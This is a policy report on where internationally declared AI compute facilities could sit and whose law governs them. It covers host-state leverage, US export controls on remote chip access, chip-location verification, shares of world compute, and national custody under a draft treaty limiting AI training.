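# Where declared AI compute facilities should sit and whose jurisdiction governs them

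## What a declared facility is and what it means to govern one

A declared facility is a data center that a state has reported to other states, or to an international body, and opened to monitoring. The term is used in proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence. Companies train and run the most capable AI systems on large clusters of advanced chips, which together make up the world's frontier compute. A government that wants to check whether a rival is keeping to a limit would therefore start by finding the rival's chips and sending someone to look at them. Nuclear inspection works similarly. States declare their reactors and uranium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects them.

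Governing such a facility means settling whose officials may enter it, whose guards protect it, whose courts hear disputes over it and who may switch it off. These powers need not all belong to the same state.

### Why a limit on AI would start with the chips

AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and easy to hide. Computing power comes from physical objects, and for that reason states can place verifiable controls on it more easily than on the other two, as Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study led from Oxford. The objects are also scarce. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that AI chips are expensive and specialized and that frontier development takes thousands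 of them. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, would let nobody keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. (An H100-equivalent is an amount of AI computing capacity equal to that of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began selling in 2022.)

A threshold of sixteen chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, is low enough that a cluster below it would need years to perform 10^24 operations, the most that the draft would allow for training any one model. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If the chips reach half that speed in practice, sixteen of them would take about four years to reach the limit, and 100,000 would take under six hours.

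Big clusters also use a lot of electricity. At 700 watts a chip, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling, so the power supply alone helps to reveal the site. Harack and colleagues think that a foreign government's satellites and spies can show the broad shape of a state's investment in computing and power, but not reliably what the machines are computing. This limit is the reason for the demand that states open the sites as well as list them.

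Gathering the chips into a few places is a separate step, and the main reason for it is convenience, since inspectors can watch ten large buildings more thoroughly than a thousand small ones. It may not be enough. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to train large models across many scattered sites with little loss, in which case inspectors would have to cover the small data centers too. Gathering the chips also has a drawback, because the fewer the sites, the more depends on whoever holds each of them.

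The technology for checking compliance is also unfinished. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules about data-center computations today, but that states probably could after five years of serious effort. Until then, people on site will have to do much of the checking. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips at first, so the question of who controls access to the facility is most pressing in the early years of an agreement.

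### No agreement in force requires any of this

As of December 2026, no international agreement in force requires a state to declare its AI chips or show them to foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their own draft does not yet exist. The closest thing to a negotiation is a set of talks between the United States and China, but they concern something else.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead the two countries' trade consultations, ran the first session in September as part of those consultations. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* gives the Chinese commerce ministry's account of how they set it up. The two presidents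 endorsed the arrangement at a summit in Washington the same week. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists the same two commitments.

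Neither commitment covers chips or data centers, and even the incident channel will take work to set up. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing those reports. A register of chip clusters would also need domestic reporting rules, plus inspectors. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

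Events in November gave little reason to think him wrong. Before a third meeting that year, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to help avoid misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and provide a direct line for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he announced that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. No written statement from the meeting includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Taiwan's UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*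 that a second session of the dialogue was due on November 27. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

No state has yet had to negotiate the terms on which it would house, guard or inspect another state's frontier compute, so any comparison of possible terms has to use hypothetical cases.

### Five things that people run together

Suppose a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents stands in Norway. A Japanese company owns the chips, a French company runs the site, and laboratories in Brazil rent computing time over the internet. People might call it a Norwegian, Japanese or French data center, depending on whether they mean where it is, who owns the chips or who runs it.

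| Question | In the example | What goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the chips stand? | Norway, the host state | Norwegian police can reach the building, and the Norwegian grid feeds it |
| Who owns them? | A Japanese company, which makes Japan the owning state | The right to sell or move them, and the loss if they disappear |
| Who operates them? | A French company | Its engineers hold the passwords and schedule the work |
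| Whose law applies? | Norway's to the site, Japan's and France's to their own companies, perhaps others' to the chips or the users | Several governments can issue orders, and the orders can conflict |
| Who has custody? | Whoever commands the guards | The power to keep everybody else out |

Jurisdiction, the legal authority to make rules, judge cases and enforce the outcome, is the hardest of the five to pin on a single state, because governments often make rules that apply outside their borders. The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that the new limits extend to overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Washington can punish a company that breaks such a rule,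 but it cannot ordinarily send its own police into a building in another country, because the state where the chips are located is normally the only one that can enforce rules on site.

Custody, which means physical possession, also differs from control, the ability to decide whether and for what the chips are used. If the Norwegian police replace the guards with their own officers, Norway has custody. The French engineers in Lyon may still be able to lock every account and erase the stored models remotely, at least until someone in Norway disconnects the network cable. If they did, Norway would hold chips that it could not use immediately. It might be able to use them a month later, after its technicians installed new software, unless the manufacturer had built locks into the hardware. The length of this delay matters a great deal to the owner, and no contract settles it.

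The Brazilian laboratories, which have no chips, guards or authority in Norway, are not in the table. But a limit on AI training restricts what customers like them do with the machines, so an inspector who knew everything about the site but nothing about its users could not tell whether the limit was being met.

### Three ways to arrange it, and four tests

Under the national arrangement, each state keeps its declared facilities on its own territory and under its own law, guards them itself, and admits inspectors. Under the neutral-host arrangement, a state outside the rivalry the agreement is meant to regulate houses other states' compute on its territory. In an international enclave, an international body administers a site on a state's territory under an agreement that limits the host's authority there.

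States could combine these approaches. Harack and colleagues outline a verification scheme that would put special-purpose checking hardware in data centers generally and add one mutually verified data center to run privacy-preserving computations. Rivals might accept shared management of a small site like that long before they accepted it for the clusters their companies depend on.

How well any arrangement works depends on four things. The first is host-state leverage, which is what a host can extract or prevent because the facility depends on its territory, power, networks and consent. The host can use this leverage crudely, by cutting the electricity, or slowly and deniably, by delaying engineers' visas, finding a problem with the building permit, or bringing up the data center in unrelated negotiations. The test is to list what the host could do without anybody's help and ask how much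 each step would hurt the owner and the host itself. A state that keeps its chips at home isn't exposed to this leverage, but it also has no foreign host that might put pressure on it.

Inspector access covers both the right to enter and the practical ability to do so. A treaty may grant entry at a day's notice while the only road to the site runs through a military checkpoint. The important details are how much warning inspectors must give, which rooms and machines they may see, who can turn them away, and what other states may conclude when someone does. States will resist access for reasons unrelated to cheating. Harack and colleagues describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance also makes them less secure, and AI clusters may hold military, commercial and personal secrets all at once.

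Legal protection means what the law forbids others to do to the site and what happens to those who do it anyway. The strongest form is inviolability, which embassies have and which bars the host's officials from entering or seizing the premises without consent. A weaker form lets the host take the property but gives the owner a claim to compensation afterwards. Neither form physically prevents a seizure, but either can deter one because courts may freeze assets, allies may object, and future foreign investors may go elsewhere.

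The last test is concentration, the share of the world's frontier compute held by one government. It affects the risk of breakout, which means reaching a forbidden capability before others can stop it, usually after barring the inspectors. The more chips a government holds, the faster it could break out and the fewer chips everyone else would have to respond with. The imaginary cluster adds to Norway's share if chips are counted by location and to Japan's if they are counted by ownership. Custody is probably the best guide to breakout risk, because a government that breaks out has to keep other people out of the building until the work is finished. But a custodian that cannot operate the chips is less of a threat than its share suggests.

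### Three hard cases

All four tests are easy to pass while everyone cooperates. The differences between the arrangements appear when someone stops cooperating, so it helps to compare them in three such cases. Each case involves a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, whose chips cost about $3 billion at the price Scher and colleagues quote for sixteen H100s.

In the first case, the host's police arrive with a decree and order the foreign staff out of the country the same day, and its soldiers hold the site and the chips. The owner still has legal title, at least according to its own courts, but the host has custody and may gain control if its technicians can get the machines working. The owner has lost $3 billion of equipment and any models and data it failed to erase in time, while the host may have gained one of the larger clusters in the world without buying it. This can happen to a foreign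 company with a data center in the host country, but not to a state that keeps its own chips at home.

In the second case, the owning state bars the inspectors. Its officials may say there has been a security incident and visits will resume next month. Other governments cannot tell whether this is true, and they have little time to find out. On the same assumptions as before, the cluster could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the ceiling in the draft treaty, in a little over three weeks. The other governments' options depend largely on who controls the site. If the owning state also commands the guards and the power supply, they can protest, impose sanctions or attack. If the chips are in another country, the host can refuse to carry out the owner's order or cut the electricity, if it is willing to quarrel with the owner.

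In the third case, war reaches the host country, which can happen without anyone breaking the agreement. A neighbor invades, or missiles aimed at something else bring down the power lines, and the staff leave for their safety. An occupying army may then take custody of chips belonging to a country that is not in the war. Someone has to decide, probably within days and with poor communications, whether to defend the site, ship the chips out, disable them or leave them. If the agreement does not name that person in advance, the first soldiers to arrive will make the decision.

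## Whose law already reaches a data center

The laws of several countries would already apply to the imaginary cluster in Norway, though no treaty covers it. An agreement on declared facilities would have to fit around those laws or override them.

Several states can make rules for the same data center if each has a recognized ground for doing so, but normally only the host state can enforce them on site. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, ruling on a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. A government whose police cannot enter the site therefore has to act against something it can reach, such as the operator's head office, bank accounts or next order of chips.

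*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) takes the recognized grounds for jurisdiction from the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, a summary of the subject by American jurists. A state may regulate conduct on its territory and conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects on its territory. It may regulate its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act. Under the protective principle, it may also act against certain threats to its security from abroad. The paper uses "jurisdictional hook" for any ground that lets a government reach something otherwise outside its authority.

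### Territory

Most of the host state's authority lies in the ordinary administration of planning permission, grid connections, environmental limits and taxes. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), estimates that a 100-megawatt data center in the United States loses about $550 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value for each year it starts late, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. Getting from project approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. A host state can therefore do considerable damage to a foreign owner's expansion plans by leaving its applications in the normal queue.

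Host countries can also demand information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs (the usual type of AI chip), according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the government follows through, Malaysia will have its own register of chips without a treaty.

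Seizure is the extreme case, and a government can do it without sending soldiers. In September 2025 the Dutch government invoked a 1952 law on the availability of goods to give itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, without taking the shares. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, where Dutch orders had no force, and the Dutch minister suspended his order in November. Each government controlled the part of the company on its own soil but could do little about the rest.

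### The nationality of the company

The best-known use of nationality to reach data centers is the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act), which the US Congress passed in 2018. Microsoft had refused to comply with an American warrant for a customer's emails because it stored them in Dublin, and a federal appeals court had agreed that existing law did not cover them. The Act requires providers subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data they hold or control, wherever they store it. A provider can ask a court to cancel an order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and compliance would risk breaking the law of a country that has signed an agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain and Australia were the first to sign. An American operator in Frankfurt has less protection and may face conflicting legal demands, since EU privacy law in principle recognizes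 a foreign court's order for personal data only if it is based on an international agreement.

The US government can obtain files from an American company's data center in Dublin without entering the building, because it can fine the company at home and the company's engineers can copy the files from anywhere. A company's nationality therefore gives its government practical power as well as the legal right to make rules, at least while the network stays connected and the company fears its own government more than the host. According to Richardson and colleagues, China has also passed laws that compel its companies to answer official requests for data regardless of where they store it.

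But the CLOUD Act covers data, and does not let a prosecutor halt a training run or count the chips in a data center. An operator that only rents out machines may also have little to disclose if its customers encrypt their work. To enforce a limit on AI training abroad, a government would need another law requiring its cloud companies to report or refuse large training runs. Richardson and colleagues, following earlier work on cloud regulation, think operators could serve as record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

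### Effects felt at home

A state may also regulate conduct abroad because the consequences reach its territory. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers providers outside the Union if people inside it use the output of their systems. A company that trains a model in Norway or Texas and sells access in Paris has to comply.

Enforcement under the effects principle depends on the company wanting something from the regulator's territory. The EU can fine a provider with European revenue and keep its product off the European market. It has very little leverage over a laboratory that sells nothing in Europe, even if the laboratory's model is dangerous enough to affect Europeans. The effects principle is therefore probably the least useful basis for stopping a rival's secret military cluster, even though it is probably the easiest one for claiming jurisdiction over the cluster.

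### Conditions that travel with the chips

The United States also claims authority over the hardware itself. Exporters of advanced AI chips need a license for certain destinations, buyers and uses, and so does anyone who later re-exports the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of these chips, but the foreign direct product rule applies American export law to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology or software. Lawyers dispute which traditional ground for jurisdiction supports extending the law this far, though the protective principle is the most likely.

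The limits on overseas data centers that Washington introduced just before the Shenzhen summit go further. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) wants to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), this business grew because Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, so data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought them and sold the computing time into China.

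The new BIS rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license when a supplier or holder of advanced chips knows that a data center is providing more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or some twenty other countries. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 of them.

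If a Chinese company bought one of the Brazilian laboratories that rent time in Norway, the French operator would need a US license to keep serving it once the laboratory was using more than 750 of the 100,000 chips. This would be true even though no American owned, ran or used the machines. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this is because BIS treats a change in the use of the chips as a new transfer, even if their present holder had no part in the original sale. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license.

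The legal basis for the BIS rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips is uncertain, and a court may narrow it. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. The agency also urged Congress to give it the power to regulate remote access through a Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. BIS now maintains that its rules have barred such rentals since 2023, but companies have built businesses on the opposite reading.

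Even if it survives, BIS cannot use it to switch off the cluster. BIS can threaten the French operator with the loss of future chips, and it can punish people and assets within American reach. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the working life of AI servers at three to six years, so losing new chips would hurt a commercial operator badly over that period but would scarcely slow a government that needed the machines for three more weeks. Smuggling weakens the threat further. *Geopolitics of AI*, from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks computing trends, reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. At the price used earlier for the Norwegian cluster, that would buy about 100,000 H100s.

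The US government considered a much wider system in early 2026. Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis saw a draft rule that would have set conditions on chip exports to almost everyone, including allies, with stricter conditions for larger installations. Even a buyer of fewer than 1,000 chips could have needed a license, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer accepted software that blocked linking them into a cluster. Orders of up to 100,000 chips would have required assurances between governments, and installations of up to 200,000 could have required visits from US export officials. Above that, the buyer's government might have had to offer security guarantees or invest in American data centers.

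The draft would have come closer to a regime of declared facilities than anything now in force, with a single government registering and inspecting them. It also shows how a state can get around the limits on its power abroad, by making the foreign government's consent to a visit a condition of selling the chips. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that licensing on this scale suggested an interest in bargaining leverage over allies. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on March 13, Freifeld reported for Reuters.

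The November rule is narrower. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it formally rescinds the AI Diffusion rule, the Biden administration's unenforced plan for licensing chips worldwide, and adds license requirements for six countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the UAE. The UAE requirement has an exception for preapproved entities. In the other five, recipients with American headquarters or an American parent need no license if the supplier reports to BIS every month. This exemption favors American companies building there, and each data center they build also comes under American authority through its owner.

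### Knowing where the chips are

A license condition is hard to enforce if nobody can tell where the chip went. The Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to carry some means of verifying that nobody has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

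Its drafters left the method open. Verification could come from inspections of the facility, statements by the company or location signals from the chip, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes. In the usual design for location signals, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge must be less than 1,000 kilometers away. This could help to establish that a chip was still in Norway and had not gone to China, but not what it was computing.

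The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm this.

In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-lawyer, points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits, and that an operator who knows the schedule can move the evidence before the auditors arrive. The text also gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

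The bill was close to becoming law in early December. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed on December 3 to include it in the annual defense bill along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century. The Trump administration had not endorsed the three measures as of mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

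### Who runs the data centers outside the United States

The amount of foreign computing power a government could reach through its companies depends on who operates the data centers. To estimate this amount, Richardson and colleagues compiled a list of 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States.

In mid-2024, researchers searched for "sovereign compute projects" in 193 states. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each country, and used Google and trade databases when it returned nothing clear. They found projects in 123 countries. They recorded 26 variables for each project, used a script to extract more information from the source pages, and checked every entry by hand. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few projects published their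 chip counts, so the researchers used investment as a proxy for computing capacity. Investment in the projects totaled $360 billion.

| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | about 0% | 1% | 0% |
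| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operate fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for almost half of the investment, because their projects are more expensive. They were the only operators with identifiable investment in 26 countries, compared with eight for Chinese companies, which were strongest in parts of Africa and South Asia. If any role counts, including funding or supplying hardware, American companies took part in 93 percent of AI investment. Every AI project that disclosed its GPUs used American designs. A government that builds a data center at home for the sake of sovereignty may therefore still find that it is subject to American jurisdiction.

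No operator was identified for 36 percent of the investment. Leaving that portion out raises the American share from 48 to 75 percent, and if every unknown operator were American, the share would be 84 percent. The American share could also be overstated, because China discloses little about its data centers and Richardson and colleagues think they undercounted them. Investment is only a rough guide to computing power, since land and labor cost more in some countries than in others. The search asked about sovereign projects, so it probably tended to find those that governments like to advertise. The data stop in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction boom. The 48 percent figure is best read as evidence that the American share is large.

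### Three counts of the world's compute

The answer to who holds the world's compute depends on which of these grounds one counts by.

About three-quarters of the world's AI compute is located in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put almost that share of advanced AI clusters there as of May 2025, and less than 5 percent in the European Union. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, gives 75 percent for the United States, 15 percent for China, under 5 percent for the EU and 5 percent for everyone else. These figures are probably not independent. MUFG credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, and the same shares appear in an Epoch dataset of AI supercomputers that covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total in early 2025. MUFG also refers to the compute that the United States "controls", which does not distinguish location from ownership. Stanford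 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centers in the United States and less than a tenth as many in any other country, but this is not a measure of compute because it gives a small server hall the same weight as a frontier cluster.

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the AI compute it tracks, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's total. Including other American owners, such as xAI and CoreWeave, would raise the US share. Epoch AI does not use strict legal criteria to attribute ownership, so a court might decide that a foreign subsidiary or a lender owns some of these chips.

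The American share is larger still when compute is counted by whose licensing rules can reach it. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, of which Nvidia supplied more than 60 percent and Google and Amazon much of the rest. Epoch AI projects that Huawei, the main Chinese maker, will produce less than 4 percent as much as Nvidia in 2026. From these figures, it seems likely that American companies designed more than nine-tenths of the world's AI compute. Only some of it needs a license today, but Washington has kept the legal power to require one anywhere.

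| Way of counting | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on its soil, 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | about 10% |
| Chips its companies own, end of 2025 | at least 71% | no firm figure | no firm figure |
| Chips of its companies' design | probably over 90% | a few percent | very few |

Richardson and colleagues combined the first two approaches. They started with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's capacity is in the United States and added 48 percent of the remainder for American operators abroad. This gave 76 percent, or 80 percent with the operator share for AI projects. The 54 percent covers large cloud data centers in general, where the American lead is smaller than in AI. The total is about 81 percent if the location shares for AI are used instead and American companies are assumed to run 56 percent of the tenth of capacity outside both the United States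 and China.

Washington may be unable to control a chip that counts as American by license. The 15 percent in China includes many Nvidia chips to which American law nominally still applies, but Washington has no operator there to instruct, and its officials cannot enter without Beijing's consent.

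## National facilities under each state's own control

National custody is the simplest of the three arrangements. The chips stay in the country where they already are, subject to its laws and protected by its guards. Foreigners come only to monitor, just as nuclear inspectors visit power stations without having authority over them.

The most detailed version for AI is Article V of the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025.

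### What Article V asks of a government

Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each government would have to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in its jurisdiction and move it into a facility declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the inspectorate that the treaty would create. Chips in separate buildings would still count as one cluster if a link faster than 25 gigabits a second joined them or if they shared a workload.

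The government must hand over a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers within the same 120 days, and renew it at least every 90 days. Moving chips, even within the same city, requires 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval, and inspectors may watch the move. A broken chip counts as a working one until the Technical Body certifies its destruction, so that a government cannot write off working chips as scrap.

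Companies keep ownership of their chips, and large data centers stay where they are. The owner of a few dozen chips may have to move them to someone else's facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If a country's chips are in more places than inspectors can cover, the Technical Body can order further consolidation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds a consolidation requirement only in the MIRI draft.

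Article V lets each government choose almost any site that inspectors can reach (the draft suggests within 12 hours of an international airport), so sites in Texas and Guizhou could both qualify. The article is meant to let outsiders monitor the chips and disable them if necessary. Scher and colleagues think large data centers can usually keep running in place while monitoring starts.

They also decided not to require that sites be away from cities, although they think the clusters could be dangerous. Many data centers already stand near cities, and if a government broke the agreement, others could probably shut its data centers down without much harm to the surroundings. That is plausible if someone cuts a cable or sends a remote command, but less so for an air strike, which the draft allows as a last resort. According to an appendix, some sites may eventually have to move away from populated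 areas.

The two versions of the commentary differ on the military status of these sites. In the paper, other agreements "might prefer to treat AI data centers as military facilities". On the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on superintelligence, they might prefer to forbid such treatment. One version is probably a mistake, but negotiators would have to settle the question because the law of war allows attacks on military objectives and forbids attacks on civilian objects.

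### Whether it is quick, local and acceptable

The case for national custody is that states could set it up quickly, it needs no new territory or foreign host, and the great powers would accept it.

The best-supported argument for keeping facilities under national control is speed. Moving the big clusters abroad could take years of construction, whereas monitoring an existing building can begin when the inspectors arrive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, though labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues would start with the clusters that could break the training limit soonest.

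| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations | When the authors expect it on the register |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | about 1 day | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

(These times are half those given earlier in the report because Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed.)

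The timetable does not fit the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to bring in every cluster of more than 16 chips. National custody is quick for chips that are already known, but the smallest clusters would evidently take much longer. Some larger ones might too, since Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, find that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner.

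The claim about territory holds for American chips in America and Chinese chips in China, but not for chips that companies already keep abroad. Article V makes each government responsible for the clusters within its jurisdiction, so in the earlier example Norway would have to declare the Japanese company's 100,000 chips and ensure that inspectors could monitor them. Norway would host Japanese compute without anyone having negotiated the terms. A small country with no suitable data center would also have to build one or send its chips to another member.

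The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar arrangement in their arms treaties, keeping custody of their own missiles while letting the other side's inspectors visit. That is a limited precedent for monitoring data centers. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, permanent monitors at former missile factories could weigh and sometimes x-ray departing vehicles, but could not enter the plants. Article VII of the MIRI draft requires continuous verification inside the data center, possibly with inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. Sensitive sites could have less physical access and more automated checks, which might make the treaty easier for armies and intelligence agencies to accept, but rivals would most want to see those sites.

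Some current proposals also lean toward facilities under national control. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and that Congress make sure companies can build data centers in America. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes in its Plan A that the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), each side would declare its own compute under this plan, and inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centers. Neither government has adopted these proposals.

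The claim about acceptance also covers only half of what each government would have to accept. Washington would gladly keep American chips under American guards, but it would also have to accept Chinese guards around Chinese chips.

### The inspected party holds the chips

The main objection to national custody is that the government under inspection also controls the guards, so it can expel the inspectors and keep every chip. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years to stop it and failed, and they would have much less time to stop a government that already had a running AI cluster.

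The draft's procedures are slow by comparison. A government accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. On the assumptions used for the Norwegian cluster, 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform more than twenty times the permitted training in those five days. Withdrawal takes 12 months' notice, during which the government must put its clusters under control approved by the treaty's Executive Council or make them permanently inoperable. A government leaving in order to use the chips would be unlikely to comply, and in a year the same cluster could perform about 1,600 times the permitted training.

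The Council might not be able to respond. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it acts by consensus, so either could apparently block a finding against itself. Other members could still act alone, since Article XII permits sabotage, seizure and military strikes against a state that is building superintelligence.

The danger of a breakout depends on how close AI already is to a dangerous capability, and nobody knows how to express that distance as a number of computing operations. Scher and colleagues concede that keeping the chips might make a breakout too fast to stop. Decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the time a breakout takes to a decade or more, but the world would lose the use of existing AI systems. They chose to keep the chips and rely on verification backed by political will.

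Gan's mathematical model of a pause between two rivals suggests that the problem also gets worse with time. The weaker country starts six months behind, and at the beginning of the pause it would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen position. Because the model assumes that computing capacity keeps doubling every six months, that time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Monitoring then has to catch cheating sooner, which costs more. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its cost to both countries after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much.

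Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The mechanism is more believable, and it applies wherever states are allowed to keep installing chips at home during a pause. The MIRI draft partly addresses this problem by allowing the Council to cap annual chip production.

The model also contains the best defense of national custody. Both sides keep their chips, so a government that catches the other cheating can restart its own program. A state that had sent its chips abroad might first have to get them back. The threat to restart deters cheating only if the government would be better off restarting than waiting. In Gan's example it would be, even though a second racing country raises the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 40 percent. But Scher and colleagues think that a superintelligence built by anyone would threaten everyone, and on that view joining the race would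 not remove the threat. Their draft relies instead on sanctions, sabotage and, in the end, force.

### Easier to watch and easier to disable

Scher and colleagues argue that consolidation itself limits breakout, because chips gathered in one place are easier to watch and disable, and a government that expects to lose its chips has less reason to attempt breakout. Koopmanschap and Barten add that chips in one facility share a power supply, so the operator can switch them all off from one place.

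Chips gathered in one place are easier to watch while inspectors are there. Expelling the inspectors would itself raise the alarm, and satellites could still detect the heat. But checking what the chips are computing requires cooperation from inside the facility. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says its methods for declared chips involve a known, legitimate owner who cooperates with the verifiers.

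Whether the chips are easier to disable depends on who physically controls the shutdown. Under national custody, the operator has to obey the government that is breaking out, and that government can post soldiers beside the circuit breakers. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, but they assess only technical feasibility and leave sovereignty aside.

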